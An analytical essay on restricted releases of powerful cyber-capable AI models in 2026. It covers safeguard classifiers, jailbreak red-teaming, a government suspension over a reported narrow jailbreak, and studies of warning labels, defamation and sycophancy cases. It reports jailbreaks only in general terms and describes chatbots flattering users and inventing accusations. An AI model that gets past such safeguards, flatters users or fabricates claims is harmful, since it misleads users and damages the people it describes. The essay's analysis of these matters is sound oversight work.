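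Security specialists call such a flaw a vulnerability, and a working method of attacking it an exploit. Defenders and criminals need much the same skill, because both have to find the flaw first. The older experimental labels, which warn that answers may be wrong, therefore don't address this risk. They can protect a user who might have trusted a wrong answer, but they don't protect a hospital from a criminal who uses a correct answer to attack it.

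Carvão (2026), in *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only*, called Anthropic's release a departure from how companies had previously released their most advanced models. OpenAI soon used the word "preview" in the same sense. Neowin reported that OpenAI was offering GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for security work, in a "limited preview" to people who defend critical infrastructure.

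### Fifty organisations, then two hundred

Anthropic announced the preview on 7 April as part of a programme for defenders. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The company offered them up to $100 million of free use of the preview to find and repair flaws in their own systems and in open-source software.

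In the weeks before the announcement, Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tools had tested five million times without detecting the flaw. The model had also combined several flaws in Linux to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of a machine. Anthropic already had working exploits, whereas OpenAI had withheld GPT-2 in 2019 over possible abuses it had not yet seen.

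Anthropic did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but it hoped eventually to release models of similar ability, which it calls "Mythos-class". It first needed safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs, and it planned to try them on a less capable Claude Opus model. It also promised to report within 90 days on what it had learned. Most experimental releases have had less of a plan, but Anthropic did not say how well the safeguards would have to perform.

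Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) update of 22 May reported that partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Mozilla had found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. The UK AI Security Institute said that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated cyberattacks from start to finish.

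The count of 10,000 is hard to check because developers usually keep a flaw secret for up to 90 days while they fix it. Anthropic gave more detail about its own scan of over 1,000 open-source projects.

| Stage, as of 22 May 2026 | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Rated high or critical by Mythos Preview | 6,202 |
| Of those, checked by people | 1,752 |
| Of those checked, real flaws of any severity | 1,587 |
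| Of those checked, confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| High or critical flaws reported to the software's maintainers | 530 |
| Of those reported, known to be repaired | 75 |

Mythos Preview was usually right that a flaw existed, but it often overestimated the severity. About 62% of the flaws that people checked were as serious as it had estimated. If the same share held for the rest, the scan found nearly 3,900 serious flaws, and the 75 known repairs cover about 2% of them. The last two rows are less certain than the others because they include some flaws that Anthropic sent to maintainers unchecked, at their request.

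Anthropic expected more repairs to follow and thought it had probably missed some. But it acknowledged that it was adding work to an overloaded system. Volunteers maintain much open-source software, serious flaws took two weeks to repair on average, and some maintainers had asked Anthropic to report more slowly.

On 2 June 2026, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, bringing the total to roughly 200 (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Many of the newcomers ran or supplied power, water, healthcare and communications services. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access.

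### What the Responsible Scaling Policy required

Withholding Mythos Preview was the most cautious release decision Anthropic had made. According to *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)*, an online summary of Anthropic's policy, the decision was a judgement about cyber risk made separately from the policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) took effect on 2 April, five days before the announcement, and by then the policy no longer contained a commitment to pause.

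If Anthropic released a model "significantly more capable" than those in its last risk report, its policy required it to publish a discussion of how the new model changed the analysis. Mythos Preview met that description. The forum post *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* argues that the company was late. Anthropic treated 7 April as the release date, but it said in its announcement that many partners had already been using the model for several weeks.

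The delay probably did little harm, since the early users were security teams who understood what they were using. But the dispute resembles the one over Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google called experimental even though it was open to everyone. Anthropic could similarly describe a model already in use at large companies as not yet released. If a duty to publish begins only at release, a company can postpone it by giving people access gradually.

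Anthropic also kept changing the policy. Version 3.3 took effect on 26 May, two weeks before the next major launch, and Tech Jack Solutions' *Anthropic RSP v3.3 Takes Effect May 26* described it as the third update in 90 days. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) followed on 8 July. Such frequent revision makes it harder for outsiders to know which rule a launch had to satisfy, though it may be sensible when models improve this quickly.

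Fortunately, Anthropic's judgement was stricter than its policy. The policy would apparently have allowed a general release of Mythos Preview if Anthropic had published the required analysis, and it also left Anthropic free to change its mind.

### One model in two versions

On 9 June, Anthropic released its next model in two versions, which let it restrict the dangerous ability without withholding the rest of the model. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, but only a small number of trusted partners could use Claude Mythos 5, which had some of those safeguards removed.

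The most important safeguards were classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check conversations for signs of misuse. If one flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead of Fable 5, and the user was told. The classifiers also checked for attempts to copy Fable 5's abilities by training another model on its answers. Anthropic made them strict enough to catch many harmless requests so that fewer harmful ones would get through. They intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

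This was a better compromise than keeping the whole model from the public, because Mythos-class models are useful for far more than hacking. Lawyers and translators, for example, don't need a model to find flaws in Linux. The compromise served biology students less well, because Fable 5 handed off most biology questions. Anthropic planned to let selected biology researchers use a version without that restriction. It also began keeping business customers' data for 30 days to investigate attacks spread over many requests.

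Before the launch, testers tried to get past the safeguards, which is known as jailbreaking. They were most concerned about a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities at once. Anthropic published these results:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Hacking tasks, with no attempt to evade the safeguards | Fable 5 made no progress |
| Single harmful requests from an outside partner, with and without 30 publicly known tricks | Fable 5 complied with none |
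| More than 1,000 hours of attempts by outsiders offered rewards | No universal jailbreak |
| A brief first round of tests by the UK AI Security Institute | Progress towards a universal jailbreak |

The last result is the least reassuring because the institute made progress despite having little time, and a longer test might well have succeeded. Anthropic acknowledged that it was probably impossible to prevent universal jailbreaks completely. It aimed to make them slow and expensive enough that it could notice an attack and stop it.

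The timing of the launch is harder to understand. On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release. A week later it said its safeguards were ready. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that the company had gone from finding no safeguards sufficient to a public release in under three months. Anthropic had been improving its safeguards throughout that period and doubled the staff working on them in the final month, so the last tests may have finished that week. But Anthropic had not published in advance the standard its safeguards had to meet, so outsiders could not tell what had changed.

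### The order of 12 June

Fable 5 was available for three days. On 12 June, the US government used export controls to order Anthropic to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals. The order applied inside and outside the United States and covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented and reported that the Commerce Department had sent it. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* described the order as an escalation in the use of export controls.

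The letter gave no details of the government's concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards, which researchers at Amazon had found. In Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company complied but made several objections:

- The government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, not a universal one.
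- The flaws that Fable 5 had identified were minor and already known, and other public models could find them without any jailbreak.
- A narrow jailbreak was not a good enough reason to recall a product from hundreds of millions of people. Applied to every developer, that standard would stop nearly all new releases.
- The government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a legal process that was transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

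Anthropic later gave more evidence for the second objection. In one case, Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic tried the same task on eight less capable models, including two from OpenAI and one from the Chinese developer Moonshot, and all of them could do it. If that is right, the suspension withheld very little that attackers could not get elsewhere.

These details come from Anthropic, which had an interest in making the finding seem minor. Officials also had to decide quickly. They knew that someone had got past new safeguards on a model whose unrestricted version was, by Anthropic's account, the best in the world at hacking. A short halt while experts checked the report would have been defensible, especially since Anthropic hosted the model and could switch it back on.

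The form of the order fits that explanation poorly. A jailbreak works equally well for an American criminal and a foreign one. The order also covered Mythos 5, whose users had no need to bypass cyber safeguards because Anthropic had removed those safeguards for them. The security teams that had just upgraded to Mythos 5 lost access to it, though Anthropic's other models were unaffected.

### The return of both models

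The restricted model, Mythos 5, came back first. The government approved it for a set of US organisations on 26 June, but Anthropic's foreign partners had to keep waiting. The government lifted the export controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the suspension.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier to block the reported technique. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that it succeeds over 99% of the time. The classifier also interrupted more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The 99% figure covers only that technique, so it is good evidence that Anthropic fixed the reported problem but gives little indication of how well the classifier would block the next technique.

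The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the Commerce Department, tested the safeguards from before and after the change. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong". This is awkward for the government because it means the department's own specialists thought well of the safeguards whose failure had apparently led the department to act.

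Anthropic argued that the episode had escalated partly because nobody had an agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it proposed to score each one on four questions:

1. How much does it let an attacker do that existing tools do not?
2. For how many different kinds of attack does it work?
3. How much skill and effort does it take to turn it into a real attack?
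4. How easily can other people find or obtain it?

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would score low on the first two. The scale would have been useful on 12 June, because the company and the government would at least have had a common measure to argue about. But it does not specify what score would justify a recall, and the companies that drafted it sell the products it would be used to judge. Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to its most advanced models and to provide staff to work alongside official testers before a broad release.

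### GPT-5.6 and the approved customers

OpenAI began a limited preview of its GPT-5.6 models on 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partly returned. About 20 companies got access at first. OpenAI had expected to stagger the release but not to face such tight limits. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly called Sam Altman to warn him against a public release without prior approval, according to Techopedia.

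The accounts differ slightly on the government's role in choosing the partners. OpenAI said that it had "shared" their participation with the government. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved them, and The Information cited an internal memo that described approval customer by customer. "Shared" suggests a smaller government role, but a company warned not to release without approval probably wouldn't give access to a customer the government opposed.

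In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI wrote that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from the people who needed them, including defenders. Altman told staff much the same, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Customer approval is hard to reconcile with his published principle of putting AI in as many hands as possible, but OpenAI accepted it as the quickest route to a general release.

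OpenAI's own rules did not require it to withhold GPT-5.6 Sol, the most powerful of the three models. The model had found flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers and some of the components of an attack, but it had not produced a complete working exploit without help, so OpenAI judged it to be below the "Critical" level for cyber risk in its Preparedness Framework. This was the second time in three months that a developer had restricted a model for reasons outside its framework for severe risks. Anthropic had decided to restrict its model itself, whereas OpenAI acted at the government's request.

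OpenAI gave its own safety reason for releasing the models in phases, which was that test thresholds could not capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools. It also said it wanted to learn whether the safeguards let legitimate users finish normal work without too many refusals and delays. Twenty companies can test that reasonably well for their own kind of work, but they are much less useful for finding out whether the safeguards stop criminals, because trusted partners have little reason to act like criminals.

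To test its safeguards, OpenAI relied on deliberate attacks. Its automated search for universal jailbreaks used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours, or about 80 years, on a single A100 AI chip. Outside experts also attacked the safeguards before and during the preview.

The preview lasted less than two weeks. 9to5Mac reported that, two days before the full launch, OpenAI was already expanding access to users around the world. Tarre (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-5.6 models with new coding push* that all three models became generally available on 9 July in ChatGPT, in the coding tool Codex and to developers. The safeguards remained in place, but customers no longer needed individual approval.

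| Release in 2026 | Who could use it | Who decided on the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, from 7 April | About 50 organisations, later about 200 | Anthropic |
| Fable 5, from 9 June | Anyone, with some subjects passed to an older model | Anthropic |
| Mythos 5, from 9 June | Project Glasswing partners | Anthropic, in consultation with the US government |
| Mythos 5, from 26 June | A set of US organisations | The US government |
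| GPT-5.6, from 26 June | About 20 companies | OpenAI, at the US government's request |
| GPT-5.6, from 9 July | Any eligible customer | OpenAI, after government clearance |

### Later releases and Anthropic's pause

Not every powerful model since then has had a restricted preview. Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to developers, businesses and consumers on the same day, and OpenAI kept the restricted stage of GPT-6 Astra internal. The smaller GPT-6.1 Terra, released on 26 October, reached subscribers gradually, but OpenAI's *GPT-6.1 Terra in ChatGPT Work, Codex, and the API* (2026) marked it as generally available from the start.

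Anthropic replaced its temporary arrangement with an ongoing one. From 6 October, security professionals could apply for one of three levels of access to its most capable models, with fewer of their requests blocked. Existing Glasswing partners would move to a level called Specialized Access. Unlike an ordinary preview, this restricted access is not a step towards opening the same version to everyone.

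On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, disclosed that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models, and delayed some launches, until it could improve the classifiers that detect misuse. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes him as writing that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". Anthropic had also limited its employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing.

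The same essay included a separate announcement that Anthropic was delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve its security and alignment. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Amodei said no incident had prompted that delay. The pause on releases applies to models that Anthropic has already built or is close to finishing. It has no fixed length and ends when the classifiers are good enough.

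Anthropic delayed launches after finding that a safeguard fell short, which is one of the clearest cases of a developer holding back products for that reason. The policy it had rewritten in February does not appear to have required the delay. However, Anthropic did not publish the standard it applied, the classifiers' scores or the names of the delayed models. After the next launch, outsiders will know that Anthropic thinks its classifiers have improved, but not by how much.

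Amodei called the delays costly, and they probably did lose Anthropic sales. Investors did not seem worried, since Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. Some safety campaigners were unimpressed. Days before the company's shares began trading in November, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Several researchers who had broken with the company argued that it was pushing the industry towards AI that builds its own successors. Pausing public releases does little about that danger, which arises inside the company. Amodei proposed separate limits for it, though he rejected a halt to all AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

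### How much time the defenders gained

The best argument for a restricted preview is that it lets defenders repair flaws before attackers have an equally good tool for finding them. Mythos Preview's results support this argument. Mozilla's 271 repairs protect everyone who updates Firefox. Those flaws would have existed without the model, and someone would probably have found many of them eventually.

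But defenders had only nine weeks between the start of the preview and the release of Fable 5, less than the 90 days developers usually get to repair a single flaw before its finder makes it public. By late May, maintainers were known to have repaired only 14% of the serious open-source flaws Anthropic had reported to them. A flaw a partner found in June might not have been repaired until autumn.

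Fable 5's safeguards were meant to stop the public from using the model to find the same flaws, which gave defenders more time to fix them. The preview's value therefore depends on how well the safeguards work. Defenders keep their advantage after the public launch if the safeguards hold, but a universal jailbreak would give attackers the same ability while thousands of flaws are still unfixed.

How much time a restricted preview gives defenders also depends on other companies. On 2 June, Anthropic expected many other developers to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months. Less than four weeks later, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits, while producing about a third as much text. Sol also had strong safeguards, and one test does not show that two models are equally capable. Still, a single company limiting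 access to its model can probably give defenders months rather than years, so how fast they can make repairs matters a great deal.

More access would not necessarily have solved that. Finding flaws was no longer the slow part of the work, and if another thousand organisations had run Mythos Preview on the same open-source code, they would have sent more reports to the same tired volunteers. Anthropic said in June that it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to repairing them. That seems the right priority, and the need for it was already clear from the May figures.

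### Unequal access and limited scrutiny

Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and developers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. About 200 organisations had Mythos Preview in June. It was reasonable to choose them by how much damage an attack on them could do. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of the new partners could affect over 100 million people.

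Unequal access matters less for shared software, because a small hospital benefits when Microsoft or Mozilla repairs a product it uses. But no partner will examine the hospital's own systems for mistakes. A large bank in the programme could examine both its own systems and the shared software. Partners in other countries faced a further disadvantage in June, when the US government restored Mythos 5 to some American organisations first.

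The case for restricting GPT-5.6 is weaker than the case for restricting Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview had no safeguards strong enough for the public, so a wide release would have given its abilities to anyone. OpenAI had tested GPT-5.6's safeguards for weeks and had assessed its abilities as below the critical level. The restriction also covered all three models, including Luna, the cheapest. The government may have had good reasons that it could not share, such as intelligence about a planned attack, although 12 days seems a short time for such a danger to pass.

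Restricted access also makes it harder for outsiders to check a developer's account of its model. Shortly before GPT-5.6's general release, Axios' *GPT-5.6 buzz builds with launch imminent* (2026) noted that independent review was limited and that many of the most enthusiastic comments came from OpenAI's own employees. Mythos Preview received better scrutiny, because the UK AI Security Institute, Mozilla and several security firms published or confirmed findings about it. But Anthropic chose the participants, most of whom were looking for software flaws. An academic who wanted to study how the model treated a distressed user, or whether it gave biased advice, had no obvious way to do so.

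Publishing the test methods and results in full would help, but a detailed account of a jailbreak can teach others to use it, and nobody should expect a government to publish one. The government could still disclose which test a model had failed, how serious the failure was, and what the developer had to do to restore access to the model, none of which was in the letter of 12 June.

Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* concluded that the biggest lesson was that the government had no set process for approving frontier models. An executive order of 2 June had called for a process by August to assess models' cyber abilities and decide which models needed special treatment. With a settled process, companies would at least know what to expect before a launch. But the order required the assessment process to be classified, so the public might learn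 that the government had held back a model without learning why.

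## What the label "experimental" changes for users, courts and disclosure laws

A restricted preview protects people by keeping most of them out, whereas a warning label on a product open to anyone can protect them only if it changes what they do, for example by making them check answers or ignore bad advice. Several controlled studies have tested such warnings, and most found little effect on behaviour.

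### Whether warnings change what people do

ChatGPT has carried the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Two teams tested those exact words. For *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kiyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) gave 186 medical students three cases, each with two possible diagnoses. After a student chose one diagnosis, a message attributed to ChatGPT argued for the other. Students who saw the warning switched 15.9% of the time, and those who did not see it switched 15.3% of the time.

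The trial was too small to settle the question. Its results are compatible with the warning halving the odds of a switch or doubling them. Students in both groups paid little attention to ChatGPT, so there was little influence for the warning to reduce. The researchers had also made the cases ambiguous on purpose, so a student who switched wasn't necessarily making a mistake.

In a second, larger test, Spearing, Gile and colleagues (*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, 2025) divided 603 American adults into six groups. Most groups read a one-sided article, written with ChatGPT, in favour of cutting taxes for the rich. The article influenced readers' views, and putting ChatGPT's warning after it made no measurable difference to that influence. A longer passage explaining why AI systems produce biased or false text lowered people's general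 trust in AI, but they relied on the article about as much as before.

In a second experiment, Spearing and colleagues told some readers that this particular article contained misleading arguments. The warning reduced the article's influence modestly, but not clearly more than the general passage did. Participants were also reading about a disputed theory, which is different from asking a chatbot a question that has a right answer.

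The most encouraging result for a fixed warning comes from *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024). The researchers asked 400 people to answer two hard logic questions and estimate the number of beans in two jars. The participants then saw advice from GPT-4o, much of it deliberately wrong, and answered again. For one group, each piece of advice ended with a reminder to verify it.

| Logic questions, where the advice differed from the first answer | No reminder | Reminder |
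|---|---|---|
| Share of good advice that people followed | 66% | 71% |
| Share of bad advice that people followed | 56% | 44% |
| Ratio of the first share to the second | 1.17 | 1.62 |

A ratio of 1 would mean that people could not tell good advice from bad, so the reminder seems to have helped. A difference this large would arise by chance about four times in 100 if the reminder did nothing. But Bo and colleagues compared this ratio 12 times, across three kinds of intervention and several ways of scoring the bean task, and only this comparison passed the usual statistical test, so it is not strong evidence. Bo and colleagues also expect a fixed warning to have less effect as users get used to it.

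Warnings may be even less useful against flattery, the fault that OpenAI missed in its GPT-4o update. In a study by Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, 2,610 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot instructed to take their side. Some saw a banner throughout the conversation. A banner that said only that the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect. A more specific banner, which said that the chatbot might "agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", lowered trust in it by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, depending on the kind of trust, which is less than the 0.2 that researchers usually call a small effect.

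Neither banner reliably made people less sure they were in the right, or more willing to apologise. The banners may have had a small benefit, but the warning evidently changed people's opinion of the chatbot more than its influence on them. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery may work by making people feel understood, and the banners didn't change that feeling. People may also accept that a chatbot flatters others while doubting that it flatters them.

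Studies that ask people what they intend to do tend to give better results. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of a Safety User Interface Bundle on Verification Intentions*, showed screenshots of a chatbot to 200 Chinese adults aged 60 or over. Adding source labels and advice to check the answer raised their stated intention to verify it from 4.41 to 4.72 on a seven-point scale. When offered a panel of source information, 42% of those who saw the additions opened it, compared with 27% of those who didn't. That difference looks useful but could be due to chance, and opening a panel doesn't show that someone would phone a doctor to check the answer.

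Even a cautious user may not know which answers to check. *But it sounded confident* (Denecke and Gabarron, 2026), a small exploratory survey, asked 115 people to judge medical advice from a chatbot. More than a third agreed that an inaccurate reply about a headache with disturbed vision was accurate. Disclaimers had mixed effects on whether people said they would seek a second opinion, though the design could not separate these effects from those of other differences between the replies.

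*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, a review by Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), found that general warnings, which are among the easiest measures for a company to adopt, had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures it covered. Describing where a system tends to fail looked more promising, although few studies have tried it.

### What a permanent warning conveys

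Google put an "experiment" notice on Bard in March 2023. Nearly three years later, the audio version of a Google blog post by Richardson and King still carried the line "Generative AI is experimental". In the post, they wrote that people and businesses were moving "from exploration to integration" in their use of AI. Readers can't tell from the notice what Google is still trying to find out, or what would make the technology stop being experimental.

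*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 American adults by researchers from Google and the Ad Council, a non-profit advertising group. In the survey, 70% already thought AI made mistakes at least sometimes, and about 75% of those who gave a usable answer about checking said they checked its output at least some of the time. People may overstate how often they check, and the 11% who said they checked when a result looked suspicious or contradicted what they knew would miss a confident and plausible error.

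The survey also asked people to mark phrases they found helpful or unhelpful. "Verify the results" got about four helpful marks for each unhelpful one, compared with 1.5 for "AI can make mistakes" and about 2.5 for calling a tool "experimental and still learning". These figures show which phrases people liked but don't measure how they acted after reading them. Even so, Kelley and colleagues sensibly advised companies to avoid vague, repeated warnings and to explain how to check an answer. They thought new users might still need reminding.

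A warning that appears under every answer doesn't help a user decide which answers to trust. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers and five are wrong. A user who takes the warning seriously has to check all 100. If the developer could mark the 20 riskiest answers and four of the five errors were among them, a marked answer would have a 20% chance of being wrong, compared with about 1% for an unmarked one. The user could then find most of the errors by checking only 20 answers.

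Developers seem to have been moving the other way, at least on medicine. According to EMARKETER's *Chatbots scale back their medical advice warnings*, researchers put 500 health questions and 1,500 medical images to models from OpenAI, Google and about a dozen others. Only about 1% of the 2025 outputs included a warning that the chatbot was not qualified to give medical advice. Advice to see a doctor did not count as a warning, so some of the other answers may still have been suitably cautious.

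### A warning that helped in court

A warning can protect a company legally even if few users act on it. In May 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. ChatGPT's answer included a made-up accusation that a radio host, Mark Walters, had embezzled the group's money. According to ABA Journal, Riehl found out within about an hour and a half that the accusation was false, and he never published it. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia.

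Riehl had received several warnings. A court filing carried by Law360 quotes the notice below the text box: "ChatGPT may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts." Another notice appeared when users logged in, and the terms of use required them to verify any text before publishing it. Despite these warnings, Judge Tracie Cason let the case continue in January 2024 (Brown and Hummel, 2024, *Judge Denies Motion to Dismiss AI Defamation Suit*). But on 19 May 2025 Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial.

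The judge gave three independent reasons for the ruling, according to *One year on, what Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations* (Tedone, 2026). The first was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the accusation as fact. The general warnings supported this, as did more specific evidence. ChatGPT had told Riehl that it could not open the link to the lawsuit, according to the think tank AEI. Riehl had also admitted that he did not believe the accusation, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025). The other two reasons were that Walters had not shown OpenAI to be at fault and could not recover damages.

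The ruling on fault bears most directly on public experiments. Walters had argued that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT when it knew that the chatbot would invent facts. Judge Cason rejected this argument because it would make a developer liable for any mistake "no matter the care it took to reduce the risk of errors" (quoted in Goldman, *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*). That seems right, since negligence is a failure to take reasonable care. It also means that a developer still has to take such care, whatever notice it puts under the text box.

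The decision is a weak guide to other cases. It comes from a county trial court, so judges elsewhere don't have to follow it, and the facts were unusually favourable to OpenAI because Riehl knew the subject, had the real lawsuit, and checked the summary. The law firm Benesch calls the ruling an early signal that courts are sceptical of such claims "for now", and mentions a newer case, *Starbuck v. Google*, filed in Delaware in October 2025 over invented accusations of sexual assault. A plaintiff who could show that readers believed a chatbot's false statement and acted on it would have a stronger argument than Walters did.

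The legal standard also depends on readers heeding warnings more than the experiments suggest they do. The court asked what a reasonable person would understand after seeing the warnings, but Spearing's participants saw a similar warning and still relied on the misleading article. If that is common, a warning may protect a developer from a lawsuit without protecting the reputation of the person its chatbot falsely described.

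### Claims over advice and design

Disclaimers have been less useful to companies when the person harmed was the chatbot's user. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its website's chatbot. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate entity, and found that having correct information elsewhere on the site did not excuse the airline. Blanchard and colleagues conclude that disclosure gives organisations only limited protection. But an airline's chatbot differs from a general one because customers reasonably expect an airline to know its own rules.

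Product liability depends instead on whether a product's design or its lack of adequate warnings made it unreasonably dangerous. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued the company, its founders De Freitas and Shazeer, who were former Google engineers, and Google itself. Her 14-year-old son had died by suicide after months of conversations with the company's chatbots. The app carried a notice that everything its characters said was made up.

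In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of the claims to proceed, and treated the app as a product for the claims about defects in its design. Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether the app was defective or how much its notice would have helped the company.

The notice did little to address the harm that Garcia alleged. It warned users against mistaking fiction for fact, but a person can know that a character is invented and still become dependent on it. Even a warning about that harm may not be enough in a design case if the company could have made the product safer at reasonable cost. An experimental label could hurt the developer in such a case because it shows that the company knew the product was unfinished when it released it to the public.

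### When an experiment counts as a release

Google used the word "experimental" to explain why Gemini 2.5 Pro had no model card, and the voluntary commitments it had signed were too vague to settle whether it owed one. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, is more precise. It requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model. *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) defines deployment as giving an outside person or organisation access to the model "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software".

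Under the definition's one exclusion, a developer does not deploy a model if it gives a third party access "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model". This exclusion suits a laboratory that tests a model for dangerous abilities before launch. Without it, a developer would have to publish its report before outside testers could contribute.

If a company opens a free chatbot to anyone and labels it experimental, the better reading of SB 53 is that the company has deployed the model and owes a report on the first day. Users want help with homework or a letter to the landlord, and the company is making the model available for that use. The company could argue that its main purpose is to evaluate the model through users' feedback. That argument has some force because SB 53 does not specify whose purpose counts, but it would be much weaker if the company also advertised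 the chatbot or promised to get it to as many people as possible.

The European Union's AI Act has much the same effect. It excludes research, testing and development that take place before a company puts a system or model on the market or into service, but the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The Act also defines making a product available on the market as supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, "whether in return for payment or free of charge". A free chatbot from a commercial developer, open to people in the EU, therefore falls outside the exclusion even if the developer calls it experimental.

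The table applies both definitions to different kinds of access. It is an interpretation of the texts, and regulators or courts could disagree, especially about the middle row.

| Who gets the model | Deployed under SB 53? | On the market under the EU's AI Act? |
|---|---|---|
| A laboratory that tests it for the developer | No | Probably not |
| About 50 companies that use it on their own software | Probably | Probably, if some are in the EU |
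| Anyone, free of charge, under an experimental label | Almost certainly | Yes, if it is open to people in the EU |

On this reading, Anthropic's restricted preview of Claude Mythos counted as a deployment if the model was large enough to be covered, because the partners were using it mainly to find flaws in their own software and only secondarily to evaluate the model.

Other limits on SB 53 matter more than the label. The law covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so the developer of a chatbot that runs on a smaller model doesn't have to produce a report, however many people use it. Every developer of a larger model has to describe its languages, intended uses and restrictions. Only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue also have to summarise their risk assessments, which cover catastrophes such as help with biological weapons. Like most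 companies' own frameworks, the law therefore leaves out everyday faults such as invented facts and flattery.

Another California law applies more broadly. Since January 2026, developers have had to publish information about their training data before making a generative AI system "publicly available to Californians for use", according to CalMatters' *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*. An experimental chatbot that anyone can open fits that wording easily. But knowing where a model's training text came from gives users only a rough idea of which answers to doubt.

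### Experiments on people who did not volunteer

A developer that meets its disclosure duties may still owe its users more if it is really running an experiment on them. A university researcher who wanted to test a flawed chatbot on people would normally have to describe the study to them beforehand, submit the plan to an ethics committee and let participants leave.

Participants in the flattery experiment gave informed consent, a Stanford review board approved the study, and everyone was told afterwards that the chatbot had been set up to take their side. For *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), researchers warned participants beforehand that they might see inaccurate information. People who had talked to a chatbot arguing for a conspiracy theory then had to complete a correction before leaving.

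People who use a chatbot labelled experimental get much less information and protection than participants in a university experiment. They learn from the notice that answers may be wrong, but not what the company is trying to learn or whether other users have a different version. An independent committee may not have reviewed the plan. Calling a project an experiment brings in reviewers at a university, but employees' accounts of Bard suggest that the label gave reviewers at Google less say.

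Users can withdraw by closing the window, but they may not be able to remove what a model has already learned from their conversations, and leaving does not undo a decision they made on the model's advice. Someone like Walters cannot withdraw, because he took no part in the conversation about him.

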